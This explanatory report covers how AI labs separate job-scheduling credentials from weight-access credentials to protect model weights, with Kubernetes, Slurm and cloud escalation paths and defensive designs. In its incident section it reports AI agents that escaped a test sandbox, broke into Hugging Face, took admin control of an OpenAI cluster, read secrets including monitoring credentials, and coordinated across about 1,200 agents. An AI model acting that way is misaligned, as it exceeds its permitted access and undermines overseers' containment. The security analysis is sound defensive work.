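# Separating job-scheduling credentials from weight-access credentials, and splitting keys, to protect frontier model weights

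## Where model weights sit in an AI lab and which credentials reach them

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy research organization RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It estimates that using a stolen copy costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A thief also escapes the lab's monitoring and can train the model to stop refusing requests.

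The weights of unreleased models sit on the same clusters where researchers run their daily experiments. A cluster is a large set of networked machines, and an orchestrator, such as Kubernetes or Slurm, is the software that decides which machines run each job. Researchers, automated services and AI agents all need credentials to use the orchestrator. A credential is anything that proves who its holder is or what the holder may do, such as a password, token or signing key. People often leak credentials. RAND cites a count in which 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub contained an unprotected secret.

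A lab has to plan for someone stealing a credential or an AI agent misusing one. It can try to keep that one credential from giving access to the weights by separating the right to start a job from the right to read weights. It can also encrypt the weights and divide control of the keys. AI companies publish little about how they do either, and most of the public evidence comes from general security engineering, incident reports and draft standards.

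A hypothetical lab has a model with one trillion weights at two bytes each, so a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) takes up 2 terabytes (TB). The lab splits every checkpoint into 64 files, or shards, of 31.25 gigabytes. Three hundred people may submit jobs to the cluster, and 20 of them need to read weights directly. Real checkpoints saved during training are larger because they also hold the training state a job needs to resume.

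### One checkpoint, from training to serving

During training, the weights sit in the memory of accelerators, the specialized chips that do the arithmetic. The training job periodically saves a copy of them to storage, called a checkpoint, because hardware failures are frequent. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that hardware in the largest clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly. When a machine fails, the job typically restarts and reads the last checkpoint back in. The first reader of the stored weights is therefore a program, which reads all 64 shards and may well do so with nobody watching.

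The checkpoint is saved in object storage, which handles data as whole objects and has two basic operations, PUT to write an object and GET to read one. Any person or service with permission to GET those 64 objects can copy the model. Ordinarily that includes the storage administrators and whatever service makes backups or copies checkpoints between sites. There may be several stores. OpenAI's job notice *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes a team whose systems protect model weights "across multiple cloud environments". Copies also end up in less secure places. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, said that researchers' laptops sometimes still held them.

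Next, the lab tests what its model can do. An evaluation job can load the checkpoint onto accelerators and run test questions through it, which requires reading the weights. Or the evaluator can send the same questions to a copy that is already running and see only the answers. Most tests should give the same scores either way, so evaluators with read access to the weights often have it for convenience.

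Fine-tuning trains the model further, usually on a narrower task. The job reads the checkpoint and writes a new one, which needs as much protection as the original. If ten teams each fine-tune once, the invented lab has eleven 2 TB checkpoints to guard. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model, also work at this stage. Some of them say they need to read large parts of the weights freely, though others in the field disagree.

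Once the lab deploys the model, inference servers load the weights into accelerator memory and keep them there, because the chips must read them for every token. Customers and employees send prompts and get text back, and only the serving software accesses the weights. Labs often rent these servers, which gives the cloud company's staff some access to the machines. Whom a lab should count as an insider is disputed. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post about that company's safety policy, argues that "insiders" in the policy means Anthropic's own employees and leaves out people at Amazon or Google whose systems process the weights.

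RAND identifies five environments that need protection: training, research, internal deployment, public deployment through an API, and on-premises deployment, where another organization runs the model. It also notes that most uses of weights do not require flexible access to the full set.

### The four zones of an AI data center

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into four zones:

- The access zone faces outward. Users and administrators log in there, and a gateway takes in requests for running models.
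- The management zone holds the tools with which administrators configure machines, manage identities and watch for trouble.
- The computing zone holds the accelerators and the fast networks between them.
- The data storage zone holds datasets, checkpoints and other files.

A checkpoint at rest belongs to the storage zone, and a working copy of the weights sits in the computing zone while a job uses it. The orchestrator probably belongs to the management zone, because NIST's earlier model of supercomputing centers puts job schedulers there and the new draft says that the management zone of an AI data center operates similarly. But the draft discusses Slurm and Kubernetes under the computing zone's software. Both placements make sense because the controller that makes the scheduling decisions runs on management machines, while a small program on every compute node carries out its instructions.

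The orchestrator and the stored checkpoints sit in different zones. To place a job, the orchestrator needs only the number of accelerators, the run time and the priority, so a lab could in principle run the whole scheduling system without giving it any right to read weights. But the computing zone receives both jobs from the orchestrator and weights from storage, so permission to run a job there can turn into access to weights.

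The management zone has a second route to the servers through their baseboard management controllers. These are small separate computers that let administrators restart a server, update its firmware and control how it boots, all without the main operating system. The controllers connect to the management zone over their own network, and Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses that let an attacker move from a controller to its server. An administrator's credential for that network may therefore give control of a machine that has weights in memory, even if the credential includes no explicit permission to access them.

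Stolen weights can also leave through that network. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), lists three exits: the main networks, the management networks and covert channels. It adds that weights are unusually defensible because they are terabytes in size, so nobody can memorize them and moving them unnoticed is hard. Even so, over a steady connection of one gigabit per second, the invented lab's 2 TB of weights could be copied out in about four and a half hours.

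NIST's document is an initial draft, open for comment until September 25, 2026. It describes a reference design, and labs may draw their boundaries elsewhere.

### Three kinds of credential

An *orchestration credential* lets its holder start, change or stop jobs through the orchestrator. A *weight-access credential* lets its holder read stored weights or obtain the key that decrypts them. Some writers call this a model-access credential. A *query credential* lets its holder send prompts to a running model without seeing its weights.

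At least one lab has described keeping job-scheduling credentials separate from weight-access credentials. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, a company post from June 2024, says an internal service called AccessManager handles requests for sensitive resources. Access to research storage that contains weights needs approval from several parties, and grants for sensitive resources expire. Job scheduling had its own controls, and Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, a trade-press summary of the same post, lists role-based permissions in Kubernetes separately from AccessManager. By the company's own account, at least, a researcher with a Kubernetes role did not automatically have approval to open the weight store.

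The risk of a leak depends partly on how many people hold each kind of credential. Sella Nevo, who directed the RAND center behind the 2024 report, said in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the labs that took security most seriously. Nevo granted that model developers, infrastructure developers and interpretability researchers do in some sense need this access. But if a lab could be only 98% sure that each person with full read access wouldn't leak the weights, the chance that at least one of *n* such people leaks them would be 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 64% for 50 people.

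In the invented lab, the formula gives 33% for the 20 people who need to read weights and 99.8% for all 300 who may submit jobs. The 98% confidence in each person is an illustration, and the formula treats people as independent. With 99.9% confidence, the figures drop to 2% and 26%. The figure for the larger group is still much higher, and it applies to the weights if every orchestration credential also opens them.

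RAND's experts disagreed on how far a lab should cut the number of people authorized to access its weights. Some insisted that a lab cannot secure its weights without reducing that number to something like the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND itself thought that restricted interfaces, which let people work with weights but not copy them, would ease much of the conflict.

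Query credentials are far more numerous, and losing one does less damage, because a lab can cut off a user of its own servers but not someone who has a copy of the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, recounts a reported breach that April in which unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. That is a serious lapse, but a lab can revoke this kind of access.

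Answers to queries leak some information about a model, and with enough of them an attacker can train a cheaper imitation, which is called distillation. Recovering the weights themselves is much harder, partly because 2 TB of weights is 16 trillion bits, far more than a billion bits of answers can determine. Nevo warned against relying too heavily on this. Copies that keep only a quarter of the bits often work reasonably well, and in a model made of eight specialist parts, one part might be enough for some purposes. Together, those two reductions would leave half a trillion bits for an attacker to recover from the invented lab. Nevo put ChatGPT's output in 2024 at 100 billion bits a day or more, and a tenth of that traffic would carry half a trillion bits in 50 days. This shows only that the quantity of information does not by itself rule out extraction. Nevo knew of no real case in which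 anyone had extracted an entire model this way, and the experts RAND consulted ranged from calling it trivial to calling it mathematically impossible.

### Reach

How dangerous a credential is depends on its reach, meaning everything an attacker who holds it can get to, including through other credentials found along the way. A credential's name is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

A graph makes this exact. Draw a node for every credential, every machine and every store of data. Draw an arrow from A to B whenever control of A is enough to obtain B. The reach of a credential *c* is then every node at which an attacker can arrive by starting from *c* and following arrows:

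R(*c*) = { *v* : a path of arrows leads from *c* to *v* }

A small version for the invented lab might look like this:

- orchestration credential → compute node → storage token → checkpoint
- weight-access credential → checkpoint
- query credential → gateway → answers from the running model

Training jobs use the storage token in the first line to load checkpoints, and in this example the lab has left it where any job on the node can read it. An orchestration credential therefore reaches the compute node, the token and the checkpoint. All 300 people who may submit jobs can get the weights, although the lab's access list names only 20. Shortening that list to ten would do little, because the path through the compute node would stay open. Blocking the node's access to the token would close that path.

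Real break-ins follow paths like this. In one of RAND's cases, attackers got into a poorly protected test server at the Sands hotel company, extracted a senior systems engineer's credentials from it and then compromised the rest of the network. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, started with outdated media software on an employee's personal computer, which nobody would have listed among the company's important systems. The attackers installed a program there that recorded keystrokes, captured the employee's password and used it to reach sensitive company material.

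Such lists also tend to omit emergency access, though a single account with it can bypass everything else in the graph. Experts told RAND that even in systems with many layers of defense, a few people in operations, legal or compliance roles may hold "break glass" access, sometimes to all the relevant encryption keys.

The simple graph must also show steps that require two things at once. For example, an attacker needs both an encrypted checkpoint and its key to read the weights. The arrow for such a step has two starting points, and the attacker must hold both to follow it. Two credentials together can therefore reach something that neither reaches alone. Encryption and split keys both work by adding steps of this kind.

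Reach also doesn't measure effort. An arrow that takes a minute to follow counts the same as one that takes a skilled team six months and sets off alarms. Reach shows which paths exist, but the lab still has to judge which attackers could follow them.

### Who attacks, and how much a lab must withstand

Attackers start from different places in the graph. Outside criminals have no credentials at first and must get one, often by tricking someone. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung by targeted phishing, hijacking phone numbers and similar methods. States can do all that with far more people, and can also tamper with hardware before delivery or stockpile software flaws unknown to anyone else. A lab may not be able to tell which kind of attacker it is facing. According to IAPS, OpenAI judged after a 2023 breach that the attacker was acting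 alone, without ties to a foreign government, and the company did not notify the authorities.

Insiders start with a working credential and some knowledge of where things are. So do AI agents, which hold the credentials the lab gave them for their work and may use them in ways nobody intended. Guo and Tomlinson count such agents among the insiders. Labs have begun to act on this worry. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models, it had paused using frontier models in its research clusters for some runs, including ones that could execute code. SecurityWeek reported that jobs running model-written or other untrusted code there must now run inside stronger sandboxes, closed-off environments that limit what a program can access.

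RAND grades defenses on a scale of five security levels (SL1 to SL5), based on the strongest attacker they can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale from weights to research ideas.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
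| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

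SL3 is the first of RAND's security levels to cover insider threats, and the first whose benchmark includes multiparty authorization and interfaces that make weights hard to copy. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3 in 2026. Both estimates come from outside the companies. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, and an industry task force that Thiergart co-leads has been working out what reaching it would take.

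RAND also lists 38 routes by which attackers might steal weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorized code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system, for instance through a forgotten and less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, such as distillation
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
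- human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion

Four of RAND's 38 attack vectors involve compromised credentials: social engineering, password guessing, the use of exposed credentials, and the expansion of access from one system to the next. Separating job scheduling from weight access does little to prevent the first three, but it limits the fourth and therefore what a thief gains from the others. It also limits what a bribed employee or a misbehaving agent can hand over. It offers much less protection against a wiretap or a tampered chip, and a lab with perfectly separated credentials can still lose its model through one unprotected copy on a laptop. RAND warns that heavy spending on one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another.

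## How permission to run jobs turns into access to weights

When a training job crashes at night and restarts, it has to load the last checkpoint without waiting for someone to log in. The lab therefore gives the job a credential for reading the weights, usually a token or a cloud role. Whoever chooses the job's code can use that credential. A researcher at the invented lab who is not among the 20 weight readers could submit a job that loads the checkpoint to continue training, or one that loads it and writes a copy somewhere else. Both jobs would send the storage service the same 64 GET requests to load the checkpoint, so those requests wouldn't reveal the copying.

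Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The deputy is a program that works for users who have fewer permissions than it does. The programmer Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a system directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output, and when one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The operating system had checked that the compiler could write there, but it had no way to check whether the user was allowed to.

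A job that holds a storage token is easier to misuse than Hardy's compiler, because the compiler's users could only pick a file name, whereas people who submit jobs write the program that uses the token.

Let A(*x*) be the data that an identity *x* may read, and let S(*u*) be the set of identities that a user *u* may give to a job. The data that *u* can read in practice is then

E(*u*) = A(*u*) ∪ { everything in A(*s*), for every *s* in S(*u*) }

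An access list for the weight store shows only whether the weights are in A(*u*). To find S(*u*), the lab has to check the rules of its orchestrator and its cloud, which differ considerably between systems.

### Kubernetes

Kubernetes runs programs in pods, which are groups of one or more containers on the same machine. Administrators divide a cluster into namespaces, for example one per team. Kubernetes gives programs identities called service accounts and stores passwords, tokens and keys in objects called Secrets.

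Anyone with permission to create pods in a Kubernetes namespace can run a pod as any service account in that namespace and gain that account's permissions. They can also mount the namespace's Secrets and storage volumes in the pod. Kubernetes' official guidance, *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*, describes both rules and advises administrators to treat boundaries inside a namespace as weak. A researcher who is denied permission to read a Secret can therefore still read it if the lab lets them create pods in the same namespace. If the lab has also linked a service account in that namespace to a cloud role that can read the weight store, the researcher can read the weights too.

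A RoleBinding grants a permission in one namespace, and a ClusterRoleBinding grants it across the whole cluster, as Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* explains. Depending on which binding an administrator uses, permission to create pods can therefore let someone use one team's service accounts or every team's.

Some other permissions are wider than their names suggest:

- Permission to list Secrets also reveals their contents.
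- Permission to create tokens for a service account lets the holder act as that account.
- "Get" permission on a machine's proxy interface sounds read-only, but it lets the holder run commands in every pod on that machine, and it bypasses the audit log.
- Permission to create storage volumes can extend to the machine's own disk, and through it to other containers' data.
- Permission to edit a namespace can let the holder relax its security settings.

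Cluster administrators can create a pod on any machine and give it full control of that machine, including access to any weights in memory. Members of the built-in group system:masters bypass every permission check, and an administrator can't revoke this by deleting their role bindings. The Kubernetes project advises against adding users to the group.

The guidance recommends enforcing one of two stricter security standards on pods run by people the lab does not fully trust. These standards keep a pod from taking over its machine, but they do not limit which of the namespace's service accounts it may run as. A pod that meets either standard can therefore still read the checkpoint by running as a service account that has access to it.

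### Slurm

Slurm, a scheduler common on scientific supercomputers, runs each job under the operating-system account of the person who submitted it. The shared file system applies its ordinary permissions to that account, so submitting a job doesn't let anyone open a file they couldn't already open. In the notation above, S(*u*) contains only *u*.

That is safer for the 280 people at the hypothetical lab who can submit jobs but don't need to read weights. It makes no difference for the other 20, because a thief who can submit jobs in their name can also read their files. A lab can easily lose the benefit for the 280 too. Suppose restarts keep failing when one researcher resumes another's run, so the team makes the checkpoints readable by a group that includes every researcher. A thief could then read the weights through any of the 300 accounts, even though nobody has changed Slurm's settings.

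Slurm's administrators can act as any user. The Slurm program on each compute node normally runs as root, the account with full control of the machine, because it has to start processes under other people's user IDs. Root can submit a job as another user. Where a cluster uses login tokens, root and Slurm's own administrative account can issue one in any user's name. Many Slurm clusters also use a single secret key, present on every machine, to authenticate who sent a request, so anyone with a copy of that key can impersonate any user. In the supercomputing model that Guo and Tomlinson build on, identity management and job scheduling both run in the management zone, so one administrator there may control both who counts as a user and what runs.

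### Cloud roles

In a cloud, a role is a set of permissions that a machine or job can use. Someone attaches the role when setting up the machine, and the cloud then gives the code running on that machine temporary credentials for the role. A researcher without permission to read the weight store can therefore still read it if they are allowed to start a machine with a role that has that permission.

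Cloud companies therefore make attaching a role a separate permission. Amazon calls it iam:PassRole, and administrators can restrict it to named roles. Google's version is the Service Account User role. If an administrator grants that role for a whole project, it covers every service account in the project, including any added later.

These permissions control who may attach a role to a new machine. If a machine already has a role, anyone who can log in to it or change the code it runs gets that role's access without needing these permissions.

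| System | Identities a submitter can give a job | Who can use any identity |
|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | Every service account in the namespaces where the submitter may create pods | Cluster administrators |
| Slurm | The submitter's own | Root and Slurm's administrators |
| Cloud | Every role the submitter may attach | Administrators of the cloud account |

Many clusters combine two of these systems. For example, a Kubernetes cluster on rented machines has both service accounts and cloud roles, so S(*u*) includes the identities from both rows.

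### Deployment pipelines and shared accounts

A deployment pipeline automatically builds software after each code change and installs it on the cluster. It needs an orchestration credential, which is often broad because the pipeline installs software for many teams. Anyone who can change what the pipeline builds can run code under someone else's identity, even if they hold no orchestration credential themselves. They may therefore be missing from the invented lab's list of 300 people.

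A compromised job can also give an attacker access to the deployment pipeline. Microsoft describes how a single compromised inference pod, even in a well-configured cluster, can expose tokens for other services in the cluster, credentials for the deployment pipeline and a cloud identity. When an attacker uses them, the requests look routine in the logs. Microsoft also reports that 51% of the workload identities (identities issued to running programs) observed in production were completely inactive. If an unused identity has read access to weights, anyone who holds its credentials can still read them.

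Shared service accounts give each job access to more weights than it needs. If the invented lab's ten fine-tuning teams share one service account, that account must be able to read all eleven checkpoints, so a job from any team can read 22 TB of weights. If each team had its own account, that account would need to read only the original and the team's own result, or 4 TB. Sharing also makes downloads harder to trace, because the storage log shows the same account name for all ten teams and an investigator can't tell from it which team's job downloaded which checkpoint.

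### The invented lab's reach

Suppose the lab runs Kubernetes, puts all research jobs in one namespace and has one service account for training, which can read the weight store. All 300 people may create pods there. Each of them then has this path:

orchestration credential → pod → training service account → 64 shards

Each of the 300 credentials gives access to the whole checkpoint, so a thief doesn't need to collect shards from several people. The access list allows 20 × 64 = 1,280 pairs of one account and one shard, while the cluster allows 300 × 64 = 19,200, which is fifteen times as many.

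All 300 paths pass through the training service account, so changing who can use that account would affect them all. The usual remedy is therefore to give jobs workload identities that their submitters can't use directly.

If each of the 300 people also runs one AI agent with its own orchestration credential, 600 credentials give access to the checkpoint. With 99.9% confidence in each holder, the chance that at least one leaks or misuses the weights rises from 26% to 45%. Even that figure may understate the risk, because 300 copies of the same model can all go wrong for the same reason.

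### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software, with some safeguards switched off. AI agents got out of the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. On July 19, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, treats the two break-ins as separate chains of events. In both cases, the agents started out as ordinary test jobs and were trying to pass a test. No person had told them to break into either system.

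OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A lab that estimated its risk one agent at a time would have missed most of this activity.

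At Hugging Face, the agents held credentials that gave very different levels of access. One, a temporary credential that identified a single worker machine, let an agent read information about that machine and its pod. When the agent tried to list more of the cluster or read the cluster's Secrets, the system denied the request.

Another credential belonged to a tool that managed access to Hugging Face's clusters. OpenAI reports that it revealed about 54 Kubernetes destinations and gave an agent administrator-equivalent access to a cluster, though at that point only for reading its inventory. Hugging Face wrote in a timeline, quoted in Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere". Hugging Face had used one credential for many clusters and tied it to system:masters, a group that Kubernetes' guidance tells administrators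 to avoid. Delinea sells identity-security products and has a reason to read the incident as an identity failure, but here it is repeating Hugging Face's own account.

The refusal shows that narrow permissions can work as intended, even against a capable agent with a valid credential. It did not protect Hugging Face, because other agents reached the same kind of secrets with other credentials. One stored object held 136 keys, so permission to read that object gave access to all of them. A storage component had permission to create pods across the whole cluster, and no admission policy (a rule that rejects dangerous pods at creation) prevented misuse of that permission.

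The agents went from one worker pod to administrator-level access on several clusters in under 13 hours. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that once the agents could run code, they gained most of their further access through exposed service credentials. It recommends minimal permissions and short-lived credentials. The credentials would have to be very short-lived to help, because a token that expired after a day would have stayed valid the whole time.

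Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it revoked and replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and tightened its admission controls. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets it hosts.

### What the agents reached inside OpenAI

On July 19 the agents became administrators of the OpenAI cluster that supported the virtual machines in which models act during training and tests. During the same run they also obtained tokens for the cloud service that stored secrets, the cloud's identity and access management, and a pipeline that built software for the test environment. They read 956 secrets. They also created load balancers, which direct network traffic to servers and may have opened some internal systems to the internet.

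According to the timeline in OpenAI's report, the agents read the secrets at 14:43 UTC but did not gain full control of the underlying machine until 15:59. The pipeline tokens came from a worker machine that they had already compromised. The agents may therefore not have needed control of the whole cluster to get the secrets. That would be worse for a lab, because far more jobs can access a worker machine than can administer a cluster.

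The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used them. One lesson the company draws is that protective controls should overlap and be independent of each other. A monitoring system is not very independent if its credentials are kept in the same store as everything else.

The monitoring raised an alert about unusual identity-related requests at 12:03 that day, two hours and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37.

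OpenAI does not say in its report whether the agents reached any model weights. It rules out effects on customer data and on the working of its products, but makes no such statement about weights. It names only a few of the 956 secrets, so the rest may or may not have included a weight-access credential. The cluster may have held no weights, because its virtual machines carried out the models' actions and the models could have been running elsewhere. The compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure was outside the scope of METR's investigation. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked key findings, but they were working for OpenAI.

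### What OpenAI changed

Many OpenAI research jobs had used the same credential for an internal service that supplied software packages. In late June, agents used that credential to gain administrator access to the service. OpenAI made its first changes over July 5 and 6, before the Hugging Face break-in, removing the credential from new research jobs and blocking the flaw the agents had used. By July 8, a day after the tests resumed, agents had found another way to the internet through the same service, one that did not depend on the shared credential.

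On July 13, agents also stole the key that the package service used to sign credentials. Six days later, agents from a different model found the key among material left over from the earlier activity and made themselves administrators again. A lab that cancels every token it has issued is still exposed if someone else holds the key that signs new ones. The reach graph therefore needs an arrow from each signing key to every identity it can sign for.

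After July 20, OpenAI removed the package service from the test environment and required every job there to run inside a small virtual machine. It is also adding network controls at two separate layers and trying to ensure that a compromised job or service can't change its own network limits. The new design assumes that attackers may take over any single job, service or machine. This assumption is also a sensible starting point for protecting weights, although OpenAI describes the measures mainly as ways to keep agents from escaping.

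The company also paused some training and dealt separately with the weights of the research model behind most of the activity. In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated the model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. The technical report adds that OpenAI moved the affected family of checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began rekeying them. Rekeying normally means encrypting data again under new keys. A lab might do that because it suspects the old keys have leaked, or to cut off everyone who still has them, but OpenAI does not give its reason. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives little detail. It mentions that the company quarantined the model's weights and is "further controlling access to model weights".

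Finding all the checkpoints took time. By July 23, OpenAI had reports that everything running on this family of models had been shut down and that the weights were locked. On July 29, it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

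## Giving job scheduling and weight access separate identities

At the hypothetical lab, anyone who may submit jobs can read the weights through the training service account. The lab can separate these permissions by moving decisions about weight access from the orchestrator to a separate access service. The orchestrator still decides which jobs run on which machines, but once a job starts, it must request the access service's permission to read a given checkpoint.

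*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes similar aims for Google DeepMind's model weights: people should have access only if, and for as long as, they need it, and a dedicated team should keep checking who has access and how they use it. The paper also recommends interfaces good enough for ordinary model development, so that few people can reach the weights on their own.

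### From submitting a job to reading a checkpoint

Suppose a researcher on one of the lab's ten fine-tuning teams wants to train further from the original checkpoint.

1. The researcher submits a job with an orchestration credential. The request names a program, its settings and the number of accelerators.
2. The orchestrator checks whether the researcher may use that many machines.
3. An admission rule checks the code. It rejects the job unless the program and its settings come from reviewed source files and carry the build system's signature.
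4. The job starts and receives its own workload identity, a short-lived certificate or token that names the job.
5. The job presents this identity to the access service and asks for one checkpoint. The service checks the researcher's grant for that checkpoint, the identity of the running code, and the machine's attestation, which is signed evidence from hardware about which machine and which code are running.
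6. If everything is in order, the service issues a token that can read that checkpoint for a few minutes.
7. The job reads the 64 shards and the token expires. If the job crashes, it starts again from step 4.

The sequence combines parts documented by Google, NVIDIA and the SPIFFE project, which maintains an open standard for machine identity. None of their documents describes how a frontier lab protects its weights.

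The rule in step 5 is a conjunction. For a job that person *p* submitted, running code *k* on machine *m*, the right to read checkpoint *c* at time *t* is

Read(*p*, *k*, *m*, *c*, *t*) = Grant(*p*, *c*, *t*) ∧ Code(*k*, *c*) ∧ Machine(*m*, *t*)

where ∧ means "and". A thief with the password of someone who has no grant fails the first condition. A thief with a reader's password and a home-made copying program fails the second, and a reader who tries to run an approved program on a laptop fails the third. Under the old arrangement, every extra identity a person could give to a job added to what that person could read. In a conjunction, an extra check can only take something away.

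The token can expire after five minutes, because a job that reads 10 gigabytes per second loads the invented lab's 2 TB checkpoint in 200 seconds. A thief who copied the token and used it over a one-gigabit connection could download at most 37.5 gigabytes in that time, a little more than one shard. A one-hour token would allow 450 gigabytes, or 14 shards. But a short lifetime only limits reading from storage. A thief who controls the job itself can load the whole checkpoint in 200 seconds and send it out over the following hours.

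The grant has to last much longer than the token so crashed training jobs can restart unattended. Withdrawing a grant stops a job from getting another token, but doesn't affect weights the job has already loaded. How many people must approve a grant is a separate choice. In some designs, the access service releases a decryption key instead of a storage token.

An outage in the access service can also halt training. *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part One)* (Cappos, Gilman and colleagues, 2020) points out that software must refuse access when it cannot verify an identity, so an attack on the identity system can cause outages elsewhere. At the invented lab, a crashed training job could not reload its checkpoint while the service was down. Its accelerators would sit idle, and the lab would be strongly tempted to build a bypass.

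### Linking the job to the person

A job runs under its own identity, so the access service needs a way to identify the user whose grant it must check. NVIDIA's *Credential Propagation*, part of the documentation for its NeMo platform for customizing and evaluating models, describes one way to do this. When a user submits a job, the control plane authorizes it and records the user's identity. The job receives a file with a token that identifies the workload. It sends this token to an authorization service, which verifies the token with Kubernetes, looks up the record of the submitter and returns an access token that names the submitter as the subject and the workload as the actor. When the access token is about to expire, the job repeats the exchange.

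The job can therefore run for weeks on a user's behalf without holding the user's login. NVIDIA warns that the file still needs protection, because anyone who reads it may be able to make the same exchange. The exchange covers only part of the rule above. It checks the workload's token, the stored submitter, the intended recipient, and whether anything has expired or been revoked, but it does not check the job's code or any evidence from the hardware.

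### What a stolen orchestration credential gets under each design

In the simplest design, which the invented lab used previously, jobs run under a fixed role, so a thief with any submitter's account can read everything that role can read. The lab can improve on this by moving the role into a namespace where only the 20 readers may create pods. A thief can then no longer use the other 280 accounts to steal weights, but a thief with one of the 20 can still run any code against every checkpoint the role covers.

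Alternatively, the job can carry the submitter's own token, so that storage applies that person's permissions, much as Slurm does with files. This also protects against theft of the 280 accounts. The weakness is that the token sits on a compute node for as long as the job runs. It usually gives access to everything the person can read, and it often works for whoever holds it.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends against passing received tokens along in this way. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, by employees of companies including Amazon's cloud division, Okta and OpenAI. The draft favors exchanging a broad token for a narrow one tied to a single transaction. Someone who finds the narrow token in a log or a crash dump can't use it to start a different transaction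 or change the details of the original one.

#### Workload identity with SPIFFE

SPIFFE gives each running program a name and a short-lived credential to prove it. SPIRE is the widely used software that implements the standard. A central server keeps a list of identities and the conditions a program must meet to receive each one. Every machine runs a local helper, which SPIRE's documents call an agent, though it has nothing to do with AI agents. Vega (2020), in *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, explains how a program gets its identity:

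1. The helper proves to the server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, for example, it can present an identity document that Amazon issues for that machine.
2. The server verifies this and tells the helper which identities programs on that machine may have, and under what conditions.
3. A program asks the helper for an identity. The program needs no password, because the helper looks up the program's properties in the operating system and in Kubernetes.
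4. If the properties match, the program receives a private key and a certificate signed by the server, valid for one hour by default.

SPIFFE's documents call both the machine check and the program check "attestation", although neither necessarily involves signed evidence from hardware.

How much this helps against a stolen orchestration credential depends on the conditions a pod must meet to receive the identity. Vega gives an example with four: the machine's security group, the pod's namespace, its service account and the ID of its container image (the packaged program). Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, shows a simpler entry that accepts any pod with a given namespace and service account. A thief who can create pods in that namespace would receive the identity, as with a fixed role. The lab would have replaced a long-lived secret with a one-hour certificate,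 but the thief could request a new one every hour.

Adding the image to the conditions is better, but it still leaves a gap because Kubernetes lets whoever creates a pod choose the command that runs inside the image. Most machine-learning images contain Python, so that person can run their own code by passing Python a few lines, without needing a new image. In Unit 42's test cluster, the properties the helper collected included the image and its cryptographic fingerprint, but not the command.

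SPIFFE establishes that a request comes from a particular training job, but a separate access service still has to decide whether that job may read a particular checkpoint.

#### Identity tied to reviewed code

Google closes the gap in the command line by giving a job its identity only if both the program and its settings pass a check. *Binary Authorization for Borg* (text dated May 2024) describes this check for Borg, Google's orchestrator. At least one engineer other than the author reviews most source code before it enters the shared repository. An isolated build system then turns the source into a program and signs a record of the sources, the build settings and the program's fingerprint.

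Each service has a policy that defines which code and configuration may run under its identity. By default, the code must come from the repository, and the command-line settings must have gone through the same review as code. When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller uses Binary Authorization to check the job against this policy before giving it a certificate. Only the employees responsible for a service may start jobs under its identity, and their jobs must also pass this check.

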